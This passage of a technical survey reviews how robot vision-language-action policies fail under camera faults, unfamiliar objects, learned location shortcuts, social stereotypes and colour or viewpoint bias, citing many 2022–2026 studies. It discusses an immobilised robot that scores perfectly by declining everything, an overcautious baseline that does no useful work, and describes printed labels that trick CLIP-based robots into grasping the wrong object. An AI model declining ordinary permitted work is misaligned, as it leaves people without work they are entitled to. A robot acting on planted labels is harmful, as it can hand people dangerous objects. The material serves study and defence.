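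The other remedy, which needs no retraining, replaces a failed camera's features with their average over normal images. When the scene camera's image went black, this raised π0.5's success rate from 22.7% to 64.7%, but it also raised the share of episodes with displaced objects from 6.7% to 13.3%. The policy may process the average as a valid view and move more confidently than it should without that camera. When a camera was stuck on an old image, the same replacement reduced the share of episodes with displaced objects by about 15 percentage points because it removed the outdated view.

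The replacement can also reduce success if it is used at the wrong moment. When the wrist camera went black around the time of the grasp, using the replacement lowered success from 77% to 51%. A system that switches remedies during a task therefore needs to detect which camera has failed, how it has failed and what the arm is doing.

### Delayed and contradictory views

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) covers a wider range of timing errors and conflicts between cameras. It tests three VLAs and three policies that also learn to predict future scenes, in about 196,000 simulated episodes. It doesn't specify which encoders were frozen during training, and it reports task success rather than contact or force.

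Delayed, stuck or replayed images from one camera reduced average success from 92–99% to 17–35%. Five of the six policies depended more on the wrist camera than on the scene camera. Suh and colleagues also found greater dependence on the wrist camera for faults that began with the first image. Hiding the gripper lowered success more than hiding the target, but Suh and colleagues found that erasing the objects from the wrist view lowered success more than erasing the whole robot.

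Brief blackouts or bursts of noise had little effect during the grasp but did more harm during the approach, the transport or the moments before placement. Once the fingers are in position, closing them may require little new visual information. Blur can be most severe near contact, but that isn't necessarily when a policy most needs a clear image.

The researchers altered one camera's view and left the other unchanged so that the two contradicted each other. π0.5 succeeded 79% of the time when the views disagreed about the number of objects, 57% when they disagreed about whether an object was there, and 53% when they disagreed about its position. A high success rate doesn't show that the policy resolved the conflict, since an extra object in one view may not affect the target's location.

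Suh and colleagues tested how two policies, π0.5 and GR00T, respond when the wrist and scene cameras show the target in different positions. They moved the target by 3 cm in one camera's image and compared the predicted movement with the prediction when both images showed the new position. When the gripper was within 6 cm of the target, changing only the wrist image produced 87% of the full response in π0.5 and 91% in GR00T, while changing only the scene image produced 3% and 4%. Close to contact, a correct scene image therefore does little to correct an error in the wrist image.

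In real trials with a Franka arm, *LIBERO-VPro* delayed the scene camera by one planning cycle. Success for π0.5 fell from 10 of 10 to 2 of 10 when it had to pick up and place an object, but stayed at 10 of 10 when it only had to move an object across the table. With the scene camera black, it succeeded in none of the pick-and-place trials and 1 of 10 of the simpler ones, compared with 9 of 10 on the WidowX arm. Joint readings may explain the difference, because without them π0.5 also failed every WidowX trial with a black scene camera. However, *LIBERO-VPro* doesn't specify whether π0.5 received joint readings in the Franka trials.

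## Unfamiliar objects

Suppose a robot has learned from demonstrations to move food cans from a table to a shelf, and someone puts a glass jar on the table. The encoder may give the jar almost the same features as a can, so the policy head treats the jar as a can. The features may instead distinguish the jar clearly, but the head has no suitable action because nobody demonstrated one. Or the arm may go to where the cans stood in training, regardless of what is there now.

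Any of these failures can break the jar, but each needs a different fix: another encoder, demonstrations with jars, or demonstrations with objects in more varied places. Engineers can narrow down the cause by comparing the features of the jar and the can, and by moving the jar to see where the gripper first closes.

### Images that CLIP cannot tell apart

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced the term "CLIP-blind pairs" for pairs of images that look different but get similar vectors from CLIP. The researchers searched ImageNet and a set of web images for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. For unit-length vectors, these limits correspond to Euclidean distances below 0.32 in CLIP and above 0.89 in DINOv2.

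People correctly answered 95.7% of 300 simple questions about 150 image pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two vision-language models that use CLIP's encoder, answered both questions about a pair correctly less often than the 25% expected from guessing. Both models tended to fail on the same kinds of difference as CLIP itself, with correlations above 0.7.

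One test requires matching two images to two captions, where the images differ in one of nine ways. These include orientation, number, structure and viewpoint, all of which can matter for a grasp. OpenAI's CLIP got about 20% of pairs right and SigLIP about 38%. Larger encoders and more training data helped with only two of the nine kinds of difference. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) reports a similar score for SigLIP, 39%, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the scores for individual kinds, because each has only 15 pairs.

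These scores overstate how often CLIP would confuse a jar with a can, because the researchers chose pairs on which CLIP does badly. A policy head could also amplify a distance of 0.3, so a blind pair doesn't necessarily reach the information limit described earlier. Fine-tuning CLIP can reduce the problem, and *un²CLIP* (2025) reports that it improved scores on these pairs.

No published experiment appears to have traced a robot's error to a CLIP-blind pair. *CLIP-RT* (2024) describes a CLIP-based policy that pointed at a red die when told to point at a blue one, but the error could have come from how the policy learned to use the instruction. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, frozen CLIP performed worse than DINOv2, and fine-tuning removed most of the gap. Missing detail in CLIP's features would explain this, but Jones and colleagues didn't test blind pairs.

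### Reaching the right object and failing to use it

In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured separately whether a robot approaches the right object and whether it completes the task. They listed every object in BridgeData V2, the robot recordings used for training, and built simulated tasks with household items and industrial tools that the recordings lack. Their suite, INT-ACT, has 50 tasks, and in most of them the robot must put one object on another. Each policy attempted every task three times from each of 24 starting layouts.

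An approach counted as correct if the gripper came within a small radius of the right object at any moment. The table includes π0 (the predecessor of π0.5), two other VLAs, and Octo, a policy without a pretrained vision-language model.

| Policy | What was new | Approached the right object | Grasped it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, fine-tuned | Nothing | 99.0% | 77.8% | 47.6% |
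| π0, fine-tuned | Object to pick up | 93.8% | 64.2% | 49.3% |
| π0, fine-tuned | Destination | 100% | 66.1% | 24.4% |
| Magma | Object to pick up | 96.5% | 58.3% | 24.7% |
| SpatialVLA | Object to pick up | 100% | 54.2% | 29.2% |
| Octo Base | Object to pick up | 35.1% | 13.2% | 2.4% |

When the object was new, π0 approached it in 94% of trials and completed the task in 49%. The gap was just as wide with familiar objects, so unfamiliarity can't be its main cause. The object's shape seems to matter more. The policies generally grasped a Coke can, which isn't in the recordings, more easily than a carrot, which is common in them. Changing only the destination could also shift the grasp rate by up to 40%, although the grasp should have been identical.

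The measure of approach is easy to satisfy, because most of these scenes held little besides the object and its destination. When the researchers put an orange beside a carton of orange juice, all the policies often moved the wrong object. The main paper doesn't report any policy with a frozen encoder. Fang and colleagues suggest that freezing the vision-language model might preserve more of its abilities, but they didn't test this.

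In *Future Representation Distillation for Imagination-free World Action Models* (2026), a real robot had to press the head of a pump bottle. It touched the pump head in all five trials but completed the task in only one. In another task, the researchers adapted the vision part of the policy using video and kept the action module frozen. The robot still didn't learn to open a cabinet, because better visual features can't give the action module a movement it never learned.

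Sometimes the features are adequate but the trained layers use them badly. In *Factor-Aware Mixture-of-Experts with Pretrained Encoder for Combinatorial Generalization*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) varied up to five factors at once in nine simulated tasks: object size, object colour, lighting, friction and camera position. Policies with frozen encoders succeeded in 19.7% of trials with DINOv2 and 17.8% with CLIP. Adding small trained networks between the frozen DINOv2 and the policy head raised the DINOv2 success rate to 54.2%. These networks also learned from extra demonstrations of each factor, so some of the gain may come from the additional data.

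### Going to where the object used to be

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) instructed a robot to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket after replacing the bottle with alphabet soup. The robot picked up the soup. This result alone doesn't show whether the encoder confused the two objects or the policy repeated a familiar movement.

Moving the object helps distinguish these explanations. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object in five LIBERO tasks. Five of six VLAs closed the gripper almost only at the requested object's old position. The sixth, a fine-tuned π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

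The researchers found that π0.5 could still locate the object. When the object was moved, the attention from its name to the image followed it, reaching 6.4 times the image average at the new location. They then blocked connections inside the policy. By a stricter count, the policy had made 29 correct reaches before any blocking. Blocking the connection from the instruction to the image tokens reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct connection from the instruction to the action tokens raised it to 64. The direct connection had linked the object's name to a place on the table, and this link often outweighed what the camera showed.

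Blocking the direct connection barely affected π0.5's performance in the original scenes, where it still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes. The object in those scenes is in the remembered place, so an ordinary test can't reveal the shortcut. A correction based on these findings strengthens the route through the image and suppresses the direct one. It raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8% on a larger set of moved objects, without retraining.

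Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found similar behavior on real robots in *Encoded but Not in Control*, when they asked for a different visible object in scenes that the policies knew. π0.5 went for the old target in 81% of real trials and the requested object in 11%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94% and 4%. A simple classifier could still identify the requested object from the policies' internal features with high accuracy, so information can be present in a policy without determining where the arm goes.

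*Correcting Where, Preserving How* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that five vision-language-action models had success rates of 27% to 49.5% with unseen objects on LIBERO, compared with 86% to 97.6% on the original tasks. The proposed remedy uses a separate detector to find the right object, moves the arm to a suitable starting pose beside it, and then returns control to the policy. In simulation, this raised success by up to 57 percentage points across several kinds of new combination. Often, the policies could still handle an object but failed to bring the arm to it.

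### Why training can hide the shortcut

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain such shortcuts by the lack of variety in robot data. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, the policy can infer the task from the image. In terms of information,

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much the action depends on the instruction ℓ once the image v is known. The right side measures the remaining uncertainty about the instruction given that image. If four instructions are equally likely in a scene, the limit is 2 bits. If every image of a can comes with "move the can", the limit is zero, and the policy can fit the demonstrations without using the words.

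To test this, the researchers trained a VLA with the instructions hidden and its vision-language model unfrozen. On 24 simulated household tasks, it succeeded in 44.6% of trials, close to the 47.8% of a policy that received instructions. On a part of LIBERO where the same scene allows several tasks, it succeeded in only 9.8% of trials, compared with 97.4% with instructions.

Lian and colleagues also trained a policy without instructions on two large sets of real recordings. Its training loss was 0.13, which they consider a reasonable fit, compared with 0.08 for the policy with instructions. It almost never succeeded in SimplerEnv, where the scenes look different. An ordinary policy trained on the same recordings succeeded 55.2% of the time there, so the change in scenes can't explain the whole failure. The near-zero result applies only to the policy trained without instructions, but it shows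 that a low training loss is a poor guide to behaviour in a new setting. LangForce, which rewards actions that depend on the instruction, raised success from 55.2% to 66.5%.

### Grouping features by object

Object-centred features try to give each object its own vector, called a slot. Let mᵢⱼ measure how well patch i matches slot j. The patch then contributes to that slot with weight

wᵢⱼ = exp(mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(mᵢₗ)

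Each patch's weights add up to one across the slots, so a higher weight for one slot leaves less for the others. If two slots have match scores of 2 and 0, the first gets 88% of the patch's weight.

*More Structure, Not More Capacity* (Li, Chapin and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on a simulated arm that had to carry a cube to a goal, with both in positions absent from training. All versions of the policy used a frozen DINO encoder. The policy succeeded in 55.0% of episodes with slots, 32.6% with one vector per camera and 31.7% with 16 patch vectors per camera. The slot module had received extra training on ordinary photographs, which may explain part of its advantage.

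*Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compared frozen features in simulation and on a real Franka arm. The table gives success rates in altered scenes.

| Frozen encoder | Features | Distractors, simulated | Distractors, real | New textures, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | One vector | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VC-1, trained on first-person video and ImageNet | One vector | 6% | 3% | 2% |
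| DINOv2 | Patches | 39% | 6% | 8% |
| DINOv2 with slots | Slots | 21% | 27% | 29% |
| DINOv2 with slots trained on robot video | Slots | 46% | 37% | 44% |

Slots clearly helped on the real arm, but in simulation the basic version did worse with distractors than DINOv2's patches did. The cause was slot merging, in which features of an unfamiliar object leaked into the slot for the target or the gripper. For example, a jar beside a can could corrupt the can's features. Doubling the slots from 10 to 20 raised success with distractors to 60% but lowered it in familiar scenes from 76% to about 61%, because the extra slots can split one object into parts.

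The robot did not have to pick up a new kind of object in either comparison. The results support using object-centred features when positions and surroundings are new, but they don't show whether slots would help with the jar itself.

### Marking objects without hiding the rest

Some policies use a segmentation mask, an outline of the relevant object, to remove everything else from the image. This gets rid of distractors, but it can also remove an obstacle or a person's hand. Qi and Yang (2026), in *RoboMP-DINOv2*, use the mask only as a marker. They compute DINOv2 features for the whole image and then add a learned vector to the patches inside each mask:

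sᵢ = fᵢ + pᵢ + Σᵣ mᵢᵣ eᵣ

Here fᵢ holds the features of patch i, pᵢ encodes its position, and mᵢᵣ is 1 if mask r covers the patch and 0 otherwise. The vector eᵣ marks the role of the masked object, such as the item to move or its destination. A small transformer then combines the marked and unmarked patches. Qi and Yang fine-tuned DINOv2 together with the policy, so their results don't show how well the method works with a frozen encoder.

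In seven simulated settings with added clutter, RoboMP-DINOv2 succeeded in 59.7% of trials, compared with 41.0% for a policy using DINOv2 without masks. Two policies that hid everything except the masked regions and the robot arm succeeded in 6.3% and 16.4%. When an obstacle blocked the path of a can, RoboMP-DINOv2 succeeded in 80% of trials and the better of these two policies in 3%.

To handle objects in unseen colours, Qi and Yang also recoloured the masked objects at random during training. The success rate was 72.5%, compared with 35.1% for the best alternative. Recolouring makes the policy less dependent on colour, which helps with a repainted can but could do harm if the colour indicates what a container holds. The tests included no new kinds of object. The method also needs a separate detector to draw the masks, and if that detector mistakes the jar for a can, the marker will reinforce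 the error.

### A can's grip on a glass jar

Even a correct approach can end in a dangerous grasp if the policy has misjudged the material, weight or contents. For a gripper with two fingers, the squeezing force F needed to hold an object of mass m is

F ≥ mg / 2μ

where g is 9.8 m/s² and μ is the friction between finger and object. A 400-gram can with μ = 0.4 needs about 5 newtons. An 800-gram jar of sauce with a wet surface and μ = 0.2 needs about 20. A gripper that squeezes with 10 newtons holds the can securely and drops the jar. With a thin plastic cup the error goes the other way, and the same 10 newtons may crush it and spill a hot drink.

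None of the experiments with new objects described here measured grip force or tested grasps that were wrong for an object's material or contents, so they give no estimate of how often accidents caused by the wrong force or grasp would happen.

The policy's output gives no warning either. Engineers could sample several movements from a flow-matching head and treat differences between them as a sign of uncertainty, but the samples will be similar if the policy has learned to go to one place regardless of what is there. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from the scene, the arm still moved to its usual place and closed the gripper on empty air.

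## Stereotypes, printed text and colour preferences that reach the robot's actions

An encoder trained on captioned web images learns which words tend to appear with which pictures, even when the words are not reliable evidence of what a picture shows. If a robot uses such an encoder to find the object named in an instruction, these associations can determine which object the arm picks up.

### How a small preference decides every pick

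Many robots that follow instructions divide the camera image into regions, score each region against the instruction, and send the arm to the region with the highest score. With an encoder like CLIP, the score of region r is

sᵣ = f(r) · y

where f(r) is the image vector of the region and y is the text vector of the instruction, both of length one. A depth camera then converts the winning region's position in the image into a point that the gripper can reach.

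CLIP's scores for different objects usually lie close together. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) reports that, in simulated homes, CLIP scored the requested household object between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25.

Suppose two blocks on a table differ only in the face printed on them, and someone asks for "the doctor block". CLIP gives one block a score of 0.242 and the other 0.238. With a scale t of 100, CLIP's training formula would convert these scores into probabilities of 60% and 40%, but a robot that always takes the highest score picks the first block every time. It picks the same block even if the two swap positions, because the difference in scores comes from the faces.

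The robot chooses the first block less consistently when the scores vary more at random from image to image. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.002, the robot chooses that block about 92% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.01, this falls to about 61%. A steadier camera reduces the variation, so the robot chooses the first block more often.

A VLA has no explicit step that selects the highest score, so a preference in the encoder may affect its actions more or less than in this example. Engineers have to measure the actions to find out.

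### Faces on blocks

*Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such preferences affect what a robot does. It audited CLIPort, a published system that controls an arm from an overhead colour-and-depth image and a written command. CLIPort contains an unmodified, frozen CLIP model. A trained network combines CLIP's output with the image and predicts where the arm should pick something up and where it should put it down.

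The researchers tested the developers' trained policy in a simulator, with a suction gripper that could grasp any object perfectly. Each scene held a brown box and two blocks in random places. Each block had a passport-style photograph from the Chicago Face Database, whose 597 volunteers had classified their own race and sex. The volunteers all wore grey shirts, and the researchers gave each photograph a random background colour. The two people in a scene always differed in race, sex or both.

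The commands followed the pattern "pack the doctor block in the brown box". The 62 versions included words for race, gender, religion, occupation and colour, judgements such as "good" and "ugly", accusations such as "criminal", and slurs. The robot could make up to three moves per trial, so it could pack one block, both or neither. Over 1.3 million trials, it packed the blocks at these rates:

| Face on the block | Women | Men |
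|---|---|---|
| Asian | 43.5% | 49.1% |
| Black | 37.5% | 46.5% |
| Latina or Latino | 40.8% | 48.6% |
| White | 44.5% | 49.0% |

In every racial group, the robot packed women's blocks less often than men's, by 4.5 to 9 percentage points. Differences by race were larger among women than among men. Of the 28 comparisons between pairs of groups, 27 were statistically significant. However, there were so many trials that even the 0.6-point gap between Asian and Latino men was significant, so the size of a difference is more informative than whether it is significant.

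The gap was wider for the command "pack the person block". The robot left 33.5% of the blocks showing Black women where they were, compared with 18.3% of those showing White men. Both sets of blocks show people, so the command gives no reason to prefer either.

The evidence for particular stereotypes is mixed. To isolate the effect of a word, Hundt and colleagues divided each group's rate by the rate for White men under the same command. For the plain command "pack the block", the rate for Black women was 80% of the rate for White men. For "homemaker", it was 100%, a statistically significant increase. The paper also reports that the robot chose Black men about 10% more often for "criminal" than for "person", and Latino men about 10% more often for "janitor". But its results table gives p-values of about 0.10 for both words, so neither shift is statistically significant.

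Hundt and colleagues conclude that CLIP itself encodes the injustice and that robots can inherit it. The differences in the robot's actions are well established, but the experiment doesn't show how much CLIP contributed to them, because the researchers didn't run the same robot with another encoder. The trained network between CLIP and the arm had learned from household objects and may respond to ordinary properties of a photograph, such as its contrast with the grey table.

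The robot also handled only photographs and never interacted with people. Hundt and colleagues chose simulation partly for ethical reasons and partly because OpenAI's model card for CLIP ruled out any deployed use. They argue that a robot that fails such a test in simulation shouldn't proceed to physical trials. Photographs on objects matter in some jobs. For example, if a warehouse robot often fails to pack hair products with Black women on the box, the warehouse may charge more to handle those products by hand.

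### Commands that a robot should decline

No block was a correct choice for the command "pack the criminal block", because a face doesn't show whether someone has committed a crime. Hundt and colleagues argue that the robot should decline, so the command can still distinguish a good robot from a bad one. Choosing both faces equally often wouldn't be acceptable, because the robot would still be treating people as criminals based on their appearance. The researchers suggest the robot could make an emergency stop and require the user to complete some training before it resumes work. They also describe the right behaviour as an open question that affected communities should help answer.

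CLIPort took no action in 33% of trials, compared with 100% for an immobilised robot. This was probably not because CLIPort recognised that a command was inappropriate. The researchers knew of no existing method that could refuse such commands outright.

The immobilised robot is a useful baseline for measuring harm but a poor one for measuring usefulness, because it gets full marks for declining commands and can't do any work. The researchers' definition of an inappropriate command covers nearly all 62 commands, including "pack the blue block", which has a sensible answer if one photograph has a blue background. A fair test therefore needs reasonable commands as well as unreasonable ones.

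Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, built such a test for SteerViT, a vision model that highlights the part of an image described by a text prompt. The test involved no robot, but in a robot the highlighted region would give the arm its target. Some of the 72 prompts named something visible, such as "the police officer". Others named something absent from the image, such as "the pizza", or something that can't be judged by sight, such as "the criminal".

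The researchers scored SteerViT by AUROC, the probability that its output for a randomly chosen prompt it should decline looks more like a refusal than its output for a randomly chosen prompt it should answer. Guessing gives 0.5, and SteerViT scored 0.52. It always distributes 100% across the image patches, so some patch always gets the largest share.

Their remedy, SafeSteer, adds one more option, "none of these". If the patches have scores s₁ to sₙ and the new option has score s₀, the probability of declining is

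p₀ = exp(s₀) / [exp(s₀) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)]

With one patch at a score of 2, three patches at 0 and s₀ at 3, this gives p₀ = 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4 + 3) = 66%. After training, SafeSteer reached an AUROC of 0.997. At a 50% cut-off, it declined 99.8% of prompts containing sensitive words it had seen in training, but only 62% of prompts containing ones it had not. A list of forbidden words will therefore leave gaps, even when the model generalises from it.

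A simple confidence threshold works less well. It can reject "the pizza" when nothing in the image resembles one, but it often fails to reject "the criminal" because the image contains people and the model may be confident about one of them.

Robot planners also tend to act when they should decline. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models 6,069 instructions that a robot couldn't sensibly carry out in the scene shown, such as fetching an absent object or "my favourite drink". Google's robot planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, declined 16.5% of them, and 93.6% with the best prompting method. The instructions didn't include stereotypes, and the models only wrote plans, without moving an arm. As with the immobilised robot, a planner that declined everything would score 100% on this measure.

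### Why switching to DINOv2 isn't enough

Part of the bias in Hundt's experiment requires a model that links images to words. A frozen CLIP can score how well a face matches the word "homemaker". DINOv2 can't do this because it was trained without text.

The other part doesn't depend on the meaning of any particular word. The robot packed blocks with photographs of Black women less often even when the command was just "pack the block". A policy using DINOv2 could show a similar difference if its features made some photographs look less like the objects in the demonstrations.

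The component that connects DINOv2's features to language can also introduce its own stereotypes. In SteerViT, for example, the DINOv2 encoder and the text encoder are both frozen, and only the about 23 million parameters connecting them are trained. Azizi and colleagues showed SteerViT groups of four faces, moved each face through all four positions, and recorded which face the model highlighted most strongly.

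With two women and two men to choose from, the prompt "the person" selected a woman 15.4% of the time, compared with about 55% when the researchers switched off the influence of the text. With four women of different races, "the man" selected the Black woman 75.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 21.6% without the text's influence. With four people of different races, words for criminals selected the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often than words for occupations did.

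The words "criminal" and "thief" never appeared in the captions used to train the connecting layers. The frozen text encoder also placed words for crime no closer to "Black" than words for occupations. The association therefore arose in the trained connection between the two encoders. Azizi and colleagues traced it to the last two of the six connecting layers. When those two received the crime-related prompt and the first four received "the person", the model reproduced 93% of the effect.

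When SteerViT used other frozen encoders, the effect of words for crime was 4.5 points with SigLIP and 4.3 with SigLIP 2, about half as large as with DINOv2, the main version's encoder. The most biased version of SteerViT was therefore the one whose encoder was trained without text. On real photographs containing a Black person and someone of another race, the effect was smaller, at 2.6 points, but still clearly above zero.

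Where the bias arises affects how engineers can repair it. If it comes from CLIP, they can replace the encoder or try to compensate in the layers that follow. If it comes from trained connecting layers, they can keep the frozen encoder and retrain those layers, as SafeSteer does. This removed most of the racial differences while keeping the model's accuracy at locating described objects within one point of the original.

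### No measurements for current vision-language-action models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether a current VLA acts differently towards people of different races, genders, ages or skin tones, or whether these policies detect some groups of people less reliably than others. It is therefore unknown how common such differences are in current robots.

The closest recent robot experiment is in *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI models chose a route for a robot delivering a document to one of two human-resources offices, which were equally far away. One office belonged to "Tom, 25 years old, Asian" and the other to "Mary, 55 years old, American". Over 100 runs, the models consistently sent the robot to Mary. Tom and Mary differ in age, gender and background, so the result can't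 show which detail mattered. The models read these details as text instead of inferring them from a camera image, so the experiment didn't test a vision encoder.

Studies of different person detectors have reached different results on bias. A 2019 paper by Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, cited by Hundt and colleagues, found that pedestrian detection worked less well for people with darker skin. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) tested a newer detector, YOLO11, and found no significant bias by perceived gender, ethnicity or skin tone. That result may be relevant to a robot that uses YOLO11 to decide when to stop, but it doesn't apply to a VLA with a different encoder.

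Nobody has shown that a vision-language model's biased answers predict biased movements in a robot policy built on it. Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, asked five of these models whether people in photographs had traits such as being brave or polite, and found differences between groups for nearly every trait. One of the models was PaliGemma 2, from the same family as the model inside π0, but training a policy changes many of the model's weights, and the policy produces movements rather than answers.

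Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* lists discriminatory output, "including performance disparities", among the risks of its VLA. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a set of design principles for humanoid robots, recommends that developers report measures of fairness when they deploy a robot.

### When a printed word outscores the object

CLIP also responds to writing in images. Web captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as the title on a book cover, so reading those words helps CLIP match images with captions. As a result, a printed word can push an image's vector towards the text vector for that word, whatever object the word is on. Earlier research traced this effect to a few attention heads in CLIP's later layers. These heads pass information about the writing to the vector for the whole image.

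Iranmanesh and Liu tested the consequences for a simulated household robot that had to find an object, pick it up and take it somewhere. They placed a label naming the requested object where the robot would probably see it before the object. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 episodes (67.8%). In seven of these, it also completed the delivery.

The robot used a detector to find objects and a frozen CLIP encoder to identify them. If CLIP's score for a detected region was above 0.28, the robot marked that region on its map as the requested object. The label scored about as high as the real object, so a threshold high enough to reject the label would have rejected the object too. The robot then relied on the map. In several episodes it saw the label, explored elsewhere for several seconds, and came back to pick it up without checking again.

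In 37 of the 40 wrong picks, the robot picked up the label itself. In the other three, the label was partly hidden behind a knife, and CLIP applied the word to the knife. A person who had asked for a cup could therefore have received an unlabelled knife.

The 67.8% figure doesn't estimate how often household robots would make this mistake. Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to the robot themselves, whereas the original system identified objects with the detector alone, which they say isn't vulnerable to printed words. They used only the 59 of 1,199 episodes in which the robot had previously completed every step or, in most cases, every step but the final placement. The simulator also attached nearby objects to the gripper without modelling contact, and a real gripper might fail to lift a flat label.

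Other systems share this weakness. The researchers also misled Khandelwal and colleagues' unmodified CLIP navigation robot. They cite the SCAM benchmark, in which misleading handwritten words reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26 percentage points. SigLIP is vulnerable too. A printed name should have less influence on DINOv2's features, but the household experiment didn't include that encoder.

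Someone could add a misleading label deliberately, but ordinary homes also contain misleading labels. A spray bottle that once held water may now contain bleach, and a biscuit tin may hold sewing needles. A robot that relies on the label will misidentify the contents, as would a person who doesn't look inside.

Iranmanesh and Liu propose three safeguards but didn't test them. The robot could confirm an object's identity from several viewpoints before recording it, treat any region containing printed text as doubtful, or check the object again just before grasping it. Rechecking with the same encoder may not help much, because the label was still in view when the robot picked up the object. Comparing CLIP's output with that of a detector that doesn't respond to writing would provide more independent evidence.

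### Colour, shape and camera position

Preferences can also concern ordinary properties such as colour. In *RoboView-Bias*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) created 2,127 variations of a simulated task in which an arm puts a small block into a yellow box. They used 141 block colours and 21 camera positions, with smaller changes in camera angle and distance. They also varied the block's shape and starting position and the wording of the instruction, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single set-up.

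Their bias coefficient measures how much success varies when one visual property changes. For each set-up c, they calculate

CV(c) = σ(c) / (μ(c) + ε)

where μ is the average success rate across, say, all colours, σ is the standard deviation of those success rates, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The bias coefficient is the average of CV over all set-ups. If a robot succeeds 80% of the time with two colours and 20% with two others, the mean is 50%, the standard deviation is 30 points and the coefficient is 60%. Rates of 8% and 2% would also give 60%, so the coefficient needs to be read together with the success rate.

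Two of the three systems tested, MOKA and SimpleAgent, use an off-the-shelf vision-language model without training it on robot data. MOKA combines the model with separate tools for locating objects, while SimpleAgent sends the model's output to a simple movement routine. The third system, π0, was fine-tuned on 350 demonstrations. The paper doesn't specify whether any part of π0 stayed frozen.

Each success rate comes from only five runs, so rates would differ between colours by chance even if colour had no effect. If p is the average success rate, chance would produce a coefficient of about √((1 − p)/(5p)). The table compares the reported coefficients with this figure, which is this report's own calculation and assumes independent runs and equally difficult set-ups. MOKA and SimpleAgent used the Qwen-VL-Max model.

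| System | Property varied | Average success | Bias coefficient | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOKA | Colour | 22.9% | 139% | 82% |
| MOKA | Camera position | 38.1% | 92% | 57% |
| SimpleAgent | Colour | 47.8% | 107% | 47% |
| SimpleAgent | Camera position | 38.1% | 96% | 57% |
| π0 | Colour | 53.9% | 38% | 41% |
| π0 | Camera position | 30.2% | 85% | 68% |

The coefficients for MOKA and SimpleAgent are well above the chance figures. The 38% coefficient for π0 and colour is no higher than random variation would produce, so by itself it isn't evidence of a colour bias.

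Liu and colleagues identify the camera's viewpoint as the most important factor. That fits the results for π0, but MOKA and SimpleAgent have higher coefficients for colour than for camera position. In a smaller test that varied both properties together, the average coefficient was 125% for camera position and 114% for colour. Changing the camera position also altered the effect of colour more than changing the colour altered the effect of camera position. Every system failed completely from some camera positions.

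All three systems tended to succeed more often with strong colours such as red than with grey or white. The researchers suggest that the systems inherited this preference from their vision models. For π0, the preference could instead come from the robot data, if its demonstrations used red blocks. Red was the benchmark's standard colour, and the demonstrations varied the block's shape and position but not its colour.

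For MOKA, the researchers looked at the intermediate steps. Its language model described the same block as a "geometric object", a "block" and a "red block". The words "cube", "cylinder" and "object" made up over 75% of its descriptions of shapes. A separate tool then used the description to find the block. In 17.8% of cases, replacing the colour word with the name of a similar colour noticeably raised the tool's confidence. The language model and the tool therefore differed in how they named some colours, and such mismatches can send the arm to the wrong object. These results concern descriptions of shapes, and the paper's main table doesn't compare success rates between shapes.

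The proposed remedy rewrites the instruction before the robot acts. A vision-language model lists the objects in the scene with their colour, size, position and other properties. If several objects fit the instruction, a fixed rule adds a property that tells them apart, trying colour first. "Stack the cube" might become "put the small red cube on the larger cube".

This reduced MOKA's bias coefficient by 54.5% in a test that varied colour and wording. The improvements for SimpleAgent and π0 were smaller, which the researchers attribute to the simplicity of the scenes. The method does not change the encoder and depends on a vision-language model to identify colours correctly. If that model labels a shadowed white block as grey, the new instruction could be worse than the original.

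### Auditing for bias

An audit can start with the encoder. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a retrieval test for CLIP. The auditor enters a word such as "criminal", finds the 100 face photographs whose vectors are closest to the word's vector, and examines which groups the people in them belong to. The test needs no robot, but it works only for encoders that are linked to text. DINOv2 isn't, so the auditor has to test the component that adds language.

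For a complete policy, the most informative scenes differ in only one respect, such as the skin tone of the person in a photograph. Each version should appear equally often in every position, because many policies choose objects on one side of the table more often. The auditor can then subtract the result for a neutral command from the result for the command of interest. In the experiments by Azizi and colleagues, the policy selected the Black woman 75.6% of the time with the command "the man" and 38.4% of the time with "the person". The word "man" accounts for about 37 percentage points of the difference from 25%, and the other 13 or so were already present with the neutral command.

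The wording of commands also matters. Malik and colleagues worded each question five ways without changing its meaning and found that the models' answers varied with the wording. A robot that behaves fairly when told to "hand the cup to the person on the left" may not when someone words the request differently.

Auditors should report the rate for each group as well as the differences between groups. *FairLens* (Khazaie, 2026) points out that a vision-language model can show only a small difference between groups while treating all of them badly. A robot that hits 30% of people in every group would pass a test of equality. The same difference can also look large or small depending on what the auditor counts. In Hundt's "person block" trials, a gap of 15 percentage points meant that the robot moved White men's blocks 1.2 times as often as Black women's, but left Black women's blocks behind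 1.8 times as often as White men's.

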